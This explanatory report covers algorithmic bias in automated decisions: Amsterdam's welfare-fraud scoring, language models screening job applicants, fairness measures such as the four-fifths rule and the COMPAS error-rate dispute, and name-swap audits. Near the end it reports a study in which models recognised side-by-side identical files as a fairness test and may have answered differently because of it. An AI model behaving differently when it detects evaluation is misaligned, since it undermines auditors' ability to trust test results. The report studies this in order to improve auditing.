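# Algorithmic bias, opacity and responsibility for automated decisions

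## How a learned system decides about people, and what it means to answer for it

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in a computer system's results, judged against a stated standard. It matters most when an organisation uses the system to make decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job, whom to lend to or whose benefit claim to investigate. Two other problems usually come with it. The people affected often cannot find out why the system produced its result, a problem known as opacity. And because many people contributed to the result, it can be unclear who owes those affected an explanation or compensation.

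Concern about automated decisions is older than present-day AI. Abeba Birhane, in an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked on an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s and thought that such systems let large institutions reinforce their existing hierarchies. By the late 1990s algorithmic bias was a research field. The issue reached the wider public in the 2010s, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that a widely used American score for predicting reoffending was biased against racial minorities, and news came out that an Amazon recruiting algorithm had penalised women.

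Nobody wrote out by hand the rules of the systems that now cause most concern. A computer derived them from examples.

### One decision from start to finish

Amsterdam built a system called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation, and tried it on real applicants in 2023. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and documentation from the city and had the city run further tests. According to its internal papers, the city aimed to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated.

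The city trained the system on files from past investigations. Each file had a label, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict, which here was whether the application was "investigation worthy". These labelled files, the training data, had two weaknesses. The city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation. The files also covered only applications that somebody had already chosen to investigate, so more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, describe the same difficulty at a university that wants to predict which students will succeed but has no results for the applicants it rejected.

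The system makes its prediction from recorded facts called features. Smart Check had 15. Its page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists information about the applicant's address, housing, earlier benefits, assets and income. No feature stated gender or ethnic background, but the designers knew that some might act as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. In the United States, for instance, a home postcode carries a good deal of information about race, which is why Fazelpour and Danks think that merely deleting race from the data almost never works. A label can also be a proxy. The city wanted to know whether the application was wrong, and the label "investigation worthy" stood in for that.

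Training is the fitting of a rule to the labelled files. A learning procedure adjusts the rule until its predictions differ from the labels as little as possible, and the developers then try it on files that they held back. Amsterdam used a method called an Explainable Boosting Machine. In its basic form the rule is a sum:

score = σ(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅))

Each x is the applicant's value on one feature, each f is a curve that the procedure has learned for that feature, b is a starting value, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. We can therefore see how much each feature raised or lowered the score, which many other methods do not allow.

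Reading a score of 0.56 as a 56 per cent chance that something is wrong with the application would be a mistake here. Suppose that the score was accurate on training files of which exactly half were investigation worthy, that the true share among new applicants is 7 per cent, and that the two sets of files differ in no other way. By Bayes' rule, a score of 0.56 then corresponds to a chance of about 9 per cent. The real figure is unknown because nobody knows the true share, but the calculation shows how misleading a score can be when the training files are unlike those of the people it is used on.

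A score has no effect until someone sets a cut-off. In Amsterdam, an applicant who scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation, and Lighthouse Reports concluded from the results that this threshold was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports found in a separate investigation that Rotterdam's system computed a score from 315 inputs and ranked every benefit recipient in the city, with the cut-off at the top 10 per cent. The number of people flagged varies with the applications when the cut-off is a fixed score, but a fixed share flags the same number however honest the population is, and whether one person is flagged depends on everybody else's score.

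According to the register entry, when the algorithm in Amsterdam flags an application, an enforcement employee checks whether it merits investigation, a second one investigates, and an employee of another department decides on the benefit. The city concludes that there was no automated decision-making, because the algorithm's output was only advice. This is right about the final decision but less convincing about the burden on applicants. An investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home, even if the applicant had done nothing wrong and went on to receive the benefit. In the pilot, the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance of finding an application that deserved one barely changed from the old process. The city shelved the system in November 2023.

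### When the system is a language model

Smart Check learned a single task from files about that task, whereas a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from text on all kinds of subjects. Its developer builds it in two stages.

The first is pre-training. The model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes; for a language model, the task is usually to predict the next piece of a text. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, the company trained Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on public web pages, on datasets from both public and private sources, and on text that other models had written, after filtering the material and removing duplicates.

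In the second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the model's behaviour with ratings and chosen examples. Anthropic trains towards a written statement of values that it calls a constitution, and it uses crowd workers from outside platforms to choose between answers and test the model for safety. This training therefore also includes human judgements, but they are about what makes a good answer rather than who turned out to be a good employee.

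Someone can set a model like this to judge job applicants by writing it an instruction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, told each one to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to produce, for each résumé, an estimated salary, a ranked list of ten suitable jobs and a short written rationale.

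The parts of the Amsterdam decision are still there, but they are harder to find. The features are whatever the résumé contains, including the name, and nobody listed them. If the model answers in one word, no one sees a score, and the cut-off is somewhere between the résumé and the "yes". The employer does control the prompt, and writing it is a design decision even if it takes two minutes. Keita and colleagues gave the models the role of either a regular recruiter or a senior human-resources expert. Changing the role widened the gap between the salaries estimated for male and female versions of the same résumé in some models and narrowed it in others.

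### Where bias comes from, and when it is wrong

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds according to its source. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts this division among the early landmarks of the field.

Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices. Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility that Amsterdam's caseworkers were quicker to call a foreigner's application suspicious, and that their labels passed this bias on to the model.

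Bias can also be technical. Learning procedures commonly count all errors equally, which hurts small groups. Suppose 900 training files come from one group and 100 from another. A rule that is wrong about 5 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second makes 75 errors, while a rule that is wrong about 8 per cent of each makes 80. The procedure will select the first rule, though nobody involved is prejudiced against the smaller group.

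The third kind, emergent bias, arises in the context of use. Job applicants now write their letters with language models, and employers screen the letters with language models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) paired eleven writing models with nine evaluating models, for ten jobs with fifty candidates each. The evaluating models accepted letters from some writing models more readily than from others, regardless of the candidate's qualifications, and they also favoured their own output. An applicant can therefore lose out because of the writing tool they chose. The developer of either model probably could not have found this by testing that model alone.

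The three kinds of bias mix in practice, and distinguishing them mainly helps investigators look beyond the data. Birhane's entry reports a more basic complaint, that the word "bias" is too mild. Critics say it makes harm look like a technical accident and so takes responsibility away from the people who chose to build and use the system. The complaint has some force, and it is a reason to ask who made the choice behind each bias found.

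Bias in an algorithm is not always wrong, and an algorithm with no statistical bias can still be used to wrong people. Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias as systematic deviation from a norm, which may be statistical, moral or legal. Suppose 80 in 100 majority students at a university finish their degree but only 60 in 100 minority students do, because the university treats them worse. A model that predicts 80 and 60 per cent matches the record, so by that standard it has no statistical bias. If the university uses the prediction to refuse minority applicants, it penalises them for its own misconduct. If it uses the same prediction to decide who gets extra tutoring, it may help them. A model altered to predict 80 per cent for everyone would be statistically biased, and in the tutoring case it would hide the students who need help. Anyone who calls a system biased or unbiased therefore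 has to say by what standard and for what use.

### The people in the chain

Behind each result stand several people and organisations, most of whom never meet.

| Role | Amsterdam's Smart Check | Hiring with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| People recorded in the data | Applicants whom the city investigated in the past | People who wrote the training text, or whom it describes |
| Annotators, who supply labels or ratings | Staff who judged the old files | Crowd workers who choose between answers |
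| Developer, who builds or supplies the system | The city | The company that trained the model, and any vendor that built a screening product on it |
| Deployer, who uses it to decide about people | The city | The employer |
| Official or manager who acts on the result | Two enforcement employees and the one who decides on the benefit | The recruiter |
| Person affected | The welfare applicant | The job applicant |

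Amsterdam both developed and deployed its system, so it was fairly easy to know whom to ask about it. Rotterdam used a system that the consultancy Accenture had helped to build. Knowledge is even more scattered when a recruiter uses a language model in hiring, because the developer, who knows what went into the training, never sees the applicants, and the recruiter knows nothing about the training.

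Automation has also changed who holds power over decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites work by Bovens and Zouridis on public offices where automation moved discretion from the officials who deal with citizens to the managers and computer experts who turn rules into software. The official an applicant can reach may have had no say in the label, the features or the cut-off.

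### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose Smart Check flags an applicant who has made no mistake, and an investigator visits her home. Asking who is responsible can mean four different things.

Asking who is responsible for a decision can mean asking who caused it. Many people did, including a caseworker who mislabelled a similar file years before, the team that chose the cut-off and the employee who confirmed the flag.

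Responsibility can also mean blame, which applies to far fewer people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what the action might lead to, and was free to act otherwise. The caseworker with the old file fails the second condition if she had no way of knowing that her notes would be used to train a model. An employee with orders to pass on every flag may fail the third. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be blamed for a harm, but no one in the chain fairly can be.

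Accountability means that one party must explain its conduct to another that can question it and impose consequences. This duty does not depend on guilt, so the city owes the applicant an explanation of why an investigator came to her door, even if all its employees acted reasonably.

Last, responsibility can mean liability, or who has to pay. This can also be separate from blame, as when a firm pays for damage that its driver did. Nissenbaum kept liability separate from accountability because once someone has been found to pay, everyone else is excused, whereas accountability, as she understands it, applies to everyone who had a part in the outcome. An organisation can compensate the applicant without explaining the decision or changing the cut-off.

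Someone who has to answer for a learned system's decision about a person, or judge another's answer, first needs to test whether the system treats groups differently. They then need to trace any difference to the data, explain the individual result and settle who is responsible for it. The next steps are to document and correct the data and to disclose how the system works. Finally, the affected person is owed reasons, a human review and, if the decision was unlawful, a remedy.

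## Testing whether the system treats groups differently

An organisation can test a system for differences between groups in two ways. It can compare real outcomes for each group, or it can run a matched-pair test, which gives the system two copies of one file that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and checks whether the result changes. Comparing real outcomes captures every difference between the groups, including differences between the applicants themselves. The matched-pair test measures only the effect of the changed sign, but it leaves much less doubt about the cause.

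### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable result. Suppose a screening tool passes 48 of every 100 men who apply for a job and 36 of every 100 women. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 36/48 = 0.75. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law against job discrimination, has long treated a ratio under four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign. By that rule of thumb, this tool needs a closer look. New York City's audit law makes employers publish similar ratios.

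The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, and the government is now abandoning them. *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026), by the law firm NT Lakis, reports that the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines' treatment of disparate impact was inconsistent with the employment discrimination statute. The federal personnel office dropped its references to the guidelines from 31 July. The EEOC submitted its own withdrawal proposal for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision for November 2026. The ratio is simple arithmetic, so it remains useful even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

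The four-fifths rule takes no account of chance. Suppose a tool passes 48 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. A gap of 12 percentage points or more would turn up about one time in twelve even if the tool had no tendency to pass either group more often. With 1,000 of each, it would practically never happen. The ratio also changes if we count rejections instead of passes. The same tool rejects 52 men and 64 women, and 52/64 is 0.81, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The rule also ignores the size of the gap in percentage points. A tool that passes 4 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women fails the rule, while one that passes 98 and 80 per cent meets it, though the gap is 1 point in the first case and 18 in the second. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report the two rates and the number of applicants.

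The result can also depend on the cut-off score. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as selected, the model selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. If a 4 was enough, it selected White applicants most often, and men and women at nearly the same rate. If a 3 was enough, the rates were nearly the same for all groups. The estimates were imprecise, even with 801 people. Still, an employer that tests at one cut-off and hires at another doesn't know whether its system selects groups at different rates in practice.

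### Counting the mistakes

If the true outcome becomes known later, a tester can also count the system's mistakes in each group, which selection rates don't measure. For a system that flags people as high risk, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom it flagged. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it failed to flag. For Amsterdam's Smart Check, the FPR would be the share of faultless welfare applicants whom the system picked out for investigation.

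This is hard to measure because, as with Amsterdam's training files, the true outcome is missing for anyone a city never investigated or an employer never hired.

Criminal justice offers better records, because many defendants rated high risk and many rated low risk go free, and the police may arrest either again. This is one reason the best-known dispute over these measures was about COMPAS, the Correctional Offender Management Profile for Alternative Sanctions. Officials in many American states and localities use its scores to help decide bail, sentences and parole. The score is based on answers to a questionnaire, and race is not an input.

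In 2016 ProPublica compared the mistakes COMPAS made when rating Black and white defendants' risk of reoffending. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, responded with another measure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the predicted outcome. The PPV was about the same in both groups, a condition known as predictive parity, so a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants.

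Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both patterns. One of the regressions in that paper implies false positive rates of about 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white ones. The two groups also differed in their base rate, the share who reoffended, which was 51 per cent among Black defendants and 39 per cent among white ones. Chouldechova showed that the dispute follows from that difference, by way of an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no flag:

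FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate. The last factor, 1 − FNR, is the share of reoffenders the system flags. The middle factor is the number of wrong flags for every correct one. The first factor is the number of reoffenders for every person who does not reoffend, and it converts a count of wrong flags into a share of the people who could have been wrongly flagged.

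Suppose two groups of 1,200 people differ only in their base rate of reoffending. In both, 60 per cent of the system's flags are correct (PPV = 0.6) and it misses 35 per cent of reoffenders (FNR = 0.35).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate p | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffenders whom the system flags | 390 | 234 |
| All flagged people | 650 | 390 |
| People flagged wrongly | 260 | 156 |
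| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 260/600 = 43% | 156/840 = 19% |

The system catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Nobody has to intend this gap. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a system that is equal in the first two respects will wrongly flag people at different rates, unless it makes no wrong flags.

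A developer can choose which measure to give up. They could keep the flags equally reliable and lower group A's false positive rate to 19 per cent, but the system would then miss 72 per cent of the reoffenders in that group. Chouldechova estimates that the same adjustment to COMPAS would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70 per cent. Alternatively, the developer could equalise both error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, and let the reliability differ. In the example, a flag would then be right 78 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B. Chouldechova thinks using different cut-offs may be the best choice in some cases.

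The choice affects how long people spend in prison. Suppose a flag adds two years to a sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the system flags 43 per cent of group A and 19 per cent of group B, so those in group A would serve on average about six months longer.

Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap in the COMPAS data. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

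All these figures depend on records of who reoffended, which omit the many offenders the police never identify. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and every error rate computed from them are wrong, and a better formula can't correct them.

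### When a difference counts as bias

Whether the system in the table is biased against group A depends on the standard used. It is not biased by predictive parity, because its flags are equally reliable for both groups. It is biased by false positive rates and by selection rates, since it flags 54 per cent of one group and 33 per cent of the other. Philosophers disagree about which of these standards matters morally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* classifies their positions.

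Brian Hedden argues that fairness requires only one statistical condition, that a given risk score correspond to the same chance of the outcome in every group. If a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent risk for one group and 40 per cent for another, officials who treated all 7s alike would be treating people differently because of their group. Benjamin Eva proposes a similar condition, that the average scores of groups should differ as their base rates do. Lily Hu objects that each person belongs to many groups. A score that means the same for Black and white defendants will still mean different things for, say, young and old ones, unless it is perfectly accurate. No real system is perfectly accurate, so none can produce scores that mean the same for every group.

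The other camp looks at who bears the mistakes. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King hold that a decision-maker should care equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a first sign that the decision-maker does not. (In the table that ratio is equal, with 260 to 210 in group A and 156 to 126 in group B, so even measures built from the same mistakes can give different results.) Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Deborah Hellman is more cautious, and I think her view is the most useful for a tester. She treats an unequal error ratio only as a reason for suspicion, because it too depends on the base rates.

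The hardest cases are those in which the groups actually differ and the difference has unjust causes. Black Americans have on average less wealth and income than white Americans, partly because of past discrimination. A lender's system that predicts repayment accurately will therefore approve Black applicants less often, even if it has no access to their race. On one view, nothing is wrong with the system, because it measures what the lender needs to know, the lender did not create the gap, and scores that did not reflect the gap would be inaccurate.

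Hellman replies that the bank makes an earlier injustice worse when it acts on the prediction, which gives it a moral reason not to, though other reasons can outweigh this one. Benjamin Eidelson argues that the harm is the resulting society, in which economic position stays correlated with race. Individual applicants from poor neighbourhoods who would repay also have a complaint. They often have no way to show that they would, because the record contains so few of the things that predict repayment.

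These arguments call for different responses, so it matters which case a tester has found. Suppose a system predicts reliability from the references of former employers, and those employers called women unreliable for absences they overlooked in men. The women are no less reliable, so the label is wrong. This is bias even by the narrowest statistical standard, and the remedy is a better label. The lender's data are already accurate, so more careful measurement would not help. Whether the lender is justified in using them depends partly, as with the university's predictions, on whether a low score brings a penalty or extra help.

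### Changing only the name

Any differences in selection rates in the Texas school district could have come from GPT-3.5 responding to race and gender or from real differences in qualifications. To separate the two, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing the name, pronouns and a few other signs of race or gender. Across eight models, women got moderately higher ratings than men with otherwise identical applications. Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally got higher ratings than White ones.

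Economists developed this method to study human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés they sent to employers in Boston and Chicago received 50 per cent more callbacks with distinctively White names than with distinctively Black ones. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a racial gap in callbacks of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer.

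*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan, applies that design to language models. The economists took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each of 14 models saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen.

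For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the group from 2023, the counts were these. In 953 pairs the White-named candidate got a "yes" and the Black-named one a "no". In 443 pairs it was the other way round. In the remaining 22,628 both got the same answer, so those pairs add nothing to the gap, which is

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could have produced it. If the names made no difference on average, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test compares the actual split with an even one:

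χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)²/(953 + 443) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

This figure would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, and 6.63 only 1 per cent of the time. A value of 186 rules out chance for practical purposes.

The same result would easily pass the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for about 91 per cent of all candidates, so a gap of 2.12 percentage points gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.98. The difference is small but real, and an employer that looks only at the ratio will miss it.

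None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, but those results are not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, testing 14 models at a 5 per cent threshold gives about an even chance of at least one significant result by chance alone. The other four showed no clear gap. The gender results shifted in a similar way. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear gap.

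Developers may have corrected an old bias and then overcorrected. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of the Texas study, also suspect that post-training produced the preference for women and minorities. But neither study tested post-training directly, and the evidence of the old bias comes from a single model.

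Names can still affect individual answers when the gap between groups is near zero. With GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, the two candidates got different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12 per cent of the total and twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. These differences almost cancelled out, with 1,382 favouring the White name and 1,421 the Black one. Some of this may be random variation between runs, but balanced totals don't help an applicant whose "yes" turned into a "no".

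### Why other tests give different answers

Keita and colleagues found the opposite pattern for gender. They took 2,484 résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same. The five models estimated a salary for every version in both roles, regular recruiter and senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received the higher average estimate, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model.

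However, their versions differed in more than the name. Female versions contained words such as "empathetic" and male versions words such as "decisive", because people often describe women and men in those terms. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, the team tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter's role, but for only one in the expert's role. Where the name had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Some of the wording, such as "business leader", might reasonably affect a salary estimate, so not all of the gap is a response to gender itself.

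Testing for race and gender bias separately can hide patterns that appear only when the two are combined. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined them together, and the researchers summarized their final results in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). They generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and had five models score each one from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men with the same qualifications, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Women did better in all five models, and Black men did worse in most of them.

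If the researchers had compared only Black with White candidates, with as many women as men, the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been about 0.07 points, because the advantage of Black women would have offset most of the disadvantage of Black men. Even a third of a point on a scale of 100 matters, because many candidates score close to the cut-off. At a cut-off of 80, which about 35 per cent of applicants reach, that disadvantage lowered a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points.

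Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had already reported a disadvantage for Black men in 2024, in a different kind of task. They tested three models that convert each text into a list of numbers, which is then used to rank résumés by how closely they match the job description. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes racial, gender and combined biases in those rankings, and Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* highlights the disadvantage for Black men. The models favoured female-associated names in only 11 per cent of the tests.

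The age of the models explains only some of the disagreement, because four of the teams tested a version of GPT-3.5.

| Test of GPT-3.5 | What the model produced | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | "Yes" or "no" to a phone screen | Men ahead by 1.9 points | White names ahead by 2.1 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Male versions 1.0 to 1.4% higher | Many differences among six groups |
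| VoxDev | Score from 0 to 100 | Women ahead by about 0.45 points | Black men lowest, Black women highest |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Hiring rating from 1 to 5 | Women moderately higher | Minority candidates moderately higher |

The teams may have used different releases of GPT-3.5, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, the direction of the bias evidently depends on the task and the cue, not just the model. A model that gives women better scores may still suggest a lower salary for them, and a name alone is a weaker signal than a name with a title, pronouns and gendered wording. Some cues also do not work as intended. When Keita and colleagues had four models identify the group from the full profile, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but the White ones in only 8 per cent of cases.

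The prompt can also change the result. In one condition, Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary only on the name, although the models still had the whole résumé. This widened the gender gap in eight of the ten combinations. For the Mistral model acting as a regular recruiter, the gap grew from about $2,100 to $4,800. In a study that Keita and colleagues cite, Karvonen and Marks added realistic context to the prompt and found differences of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

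Test results can differ between models from the same family. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, showed no clear gap.

A newer experiment, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), suggests that the form of the test can matter as much as the names. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was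 not significant after the correction.

When the four candidates had identical files under different names, the models ranked them as equal every time. When the researchers later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89 per cent of cases. That fell to 2 per cent when the files varied in quality, which hid the comparison. This is a serious problem for any test that puts the copies side by side, because the model may be responding to the test. It matters less for Gao, Jiang and Yan, who never gave a model two candidates together.

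In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place. This was roughly twice the largest effect of race in that task, but the data are too noisy to establish that position matters more than race. A change in the wording of the instruction seemed to put Black candidates 0.32 points behind, but Vohra and Ravikiran then noticed that the Black and White names in that part of the experiment had been on different applications. Once they corrected for this, the effect fell to 0.01.

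### What an employer can conclude from one test

A matched-pair test can show only whether this version of the model, with this prompt, this kind of output and these applications, responded to the names tested. If the employer changes any of these, the result no longer applies. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats such tests as the gold standard for showing that a group sign caused a difference, but points out that repeating them every time a developer retrains the model is expensive. An employer that buys a screening product should therefore ask which version the vendor tested and whether the test used the employer's own prompt and cut-off, rather than rely on a published audit of the underlying model.

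The number of pairs tested matters just as much. If an employer tries 200 pairs on a model that behaves as GPT-3.5-turbo did, only about a dozen pairs will get different answers, and an eight-to-four split among them cannot be distinguished from chance. The employer needs roughly 1,000 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points, and roughly 8,000 for a gap of 0.61 points like GPT-4o-mini's. A finding of no significant difference therefore means little unless the tester also reports how large a difference the test could have detected.

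One way to check a test for bias is to add a known disparity to the data and see whether the test detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out there being no disparity. Their test could therefore detect large disparities in that task but could not reliably detect small ones. An employer can run the same check on its own data at little cost.

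A test that finds an effect is easier to interpret than one that finds none. If changing only the name on a file changes who gets an interview, and the difference is too large for chance, the employer has a problem whichever group gains. No theory of past injustice or differing base rates justifies the difference, because the qualifications were the same. The employer should also test combinations such as Black men, since separate tests for race and gender could both find no effect even when the system disadvantages that group.

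Passing a name test gives limited assurance, because a tool that deletes names before the model reads the file will always pass. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and the models could still infer both accurately from what was left. An employer therefore also needs to compare the selection rates of its real applicants across groups. If these rates differ but changing the name has no effect, the employer has to look for the cause in the rest of the file, the labels or the applicants' circumstances.

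## Tracing a difference to the social sources of the data

An employer that finds a difference between groups has to work out the cause before it can correct anything. It cannot help a group that is missing from the files by relabelling them, or fix unfair labels by adding more files that managers have labelled just as unfairly. One system can have several of these faults.

### Past decisions used as labels

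Dr Franglen, who worked at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to choose which applicants the school should interview. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how Franglen analysed the way admissions staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. The school hoped to save work and make selection more consistent. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection.

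The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission published its findings in February 1988, and the school accepted them, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988).

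Franglen wrote the program's rules by hand, but like many learned systems, it was built to match the past decisions of the people it was to replace. Its close match with the panel meant that it had copied the panel's prejudice along with everything else, so the match was no evidence of fairness.

The make-up of the student body did not reveal the program's bias. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had names that did not sound European, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster, another London medical school. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) attributes this to clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places after the exam results. Of the non-Caucasian entrants, 37 per cent had come through clearing, compared with 11 per cent of the Caucasian entrants. They had the grades and got in by a route that bypassed the program. An investigator can look for the same sign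 elsewhere by finding people whom the process turned down and checking how they did when they got in another way.

The problem extended beyond St George's. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, after adjustment for qualifications and some other predictors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the name on the form. Any model trained on those decisions could have learned to prefer applicants with European surnames.

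An invented hiring record illustrates how a model learns from such decisions. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 are qualified. The managers hired 320 of the qualified applicants from A, 160 of those from B, and nobody unqualified. A developer trains a model on these decisions, using files that contain a proxy for group, such as a postcode. The model scores each applicant by the share of similar past applicants whom the managers hired, so a qualified applicant gets 320/400 = 0.8 in group A and 160/400 = 0.4 in group B. At a cut-off of 0.5, every qualified applicant from A passes and nobody from B does. Without the proxy, the model cannot distinguish the groups, so it scores every qualified applicant 480/800 = 0.6 and passes them all.

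| | Managers | Model with the proxy | Model without the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified A selected, of 400 | 320 | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified B selected, of 400 | 160 | 0 | 400 |
| Agrees with the managers' decisions | | 88% | 84% |
| Agrees with applicants' actual qualifications | 84% | 80% | 100% |

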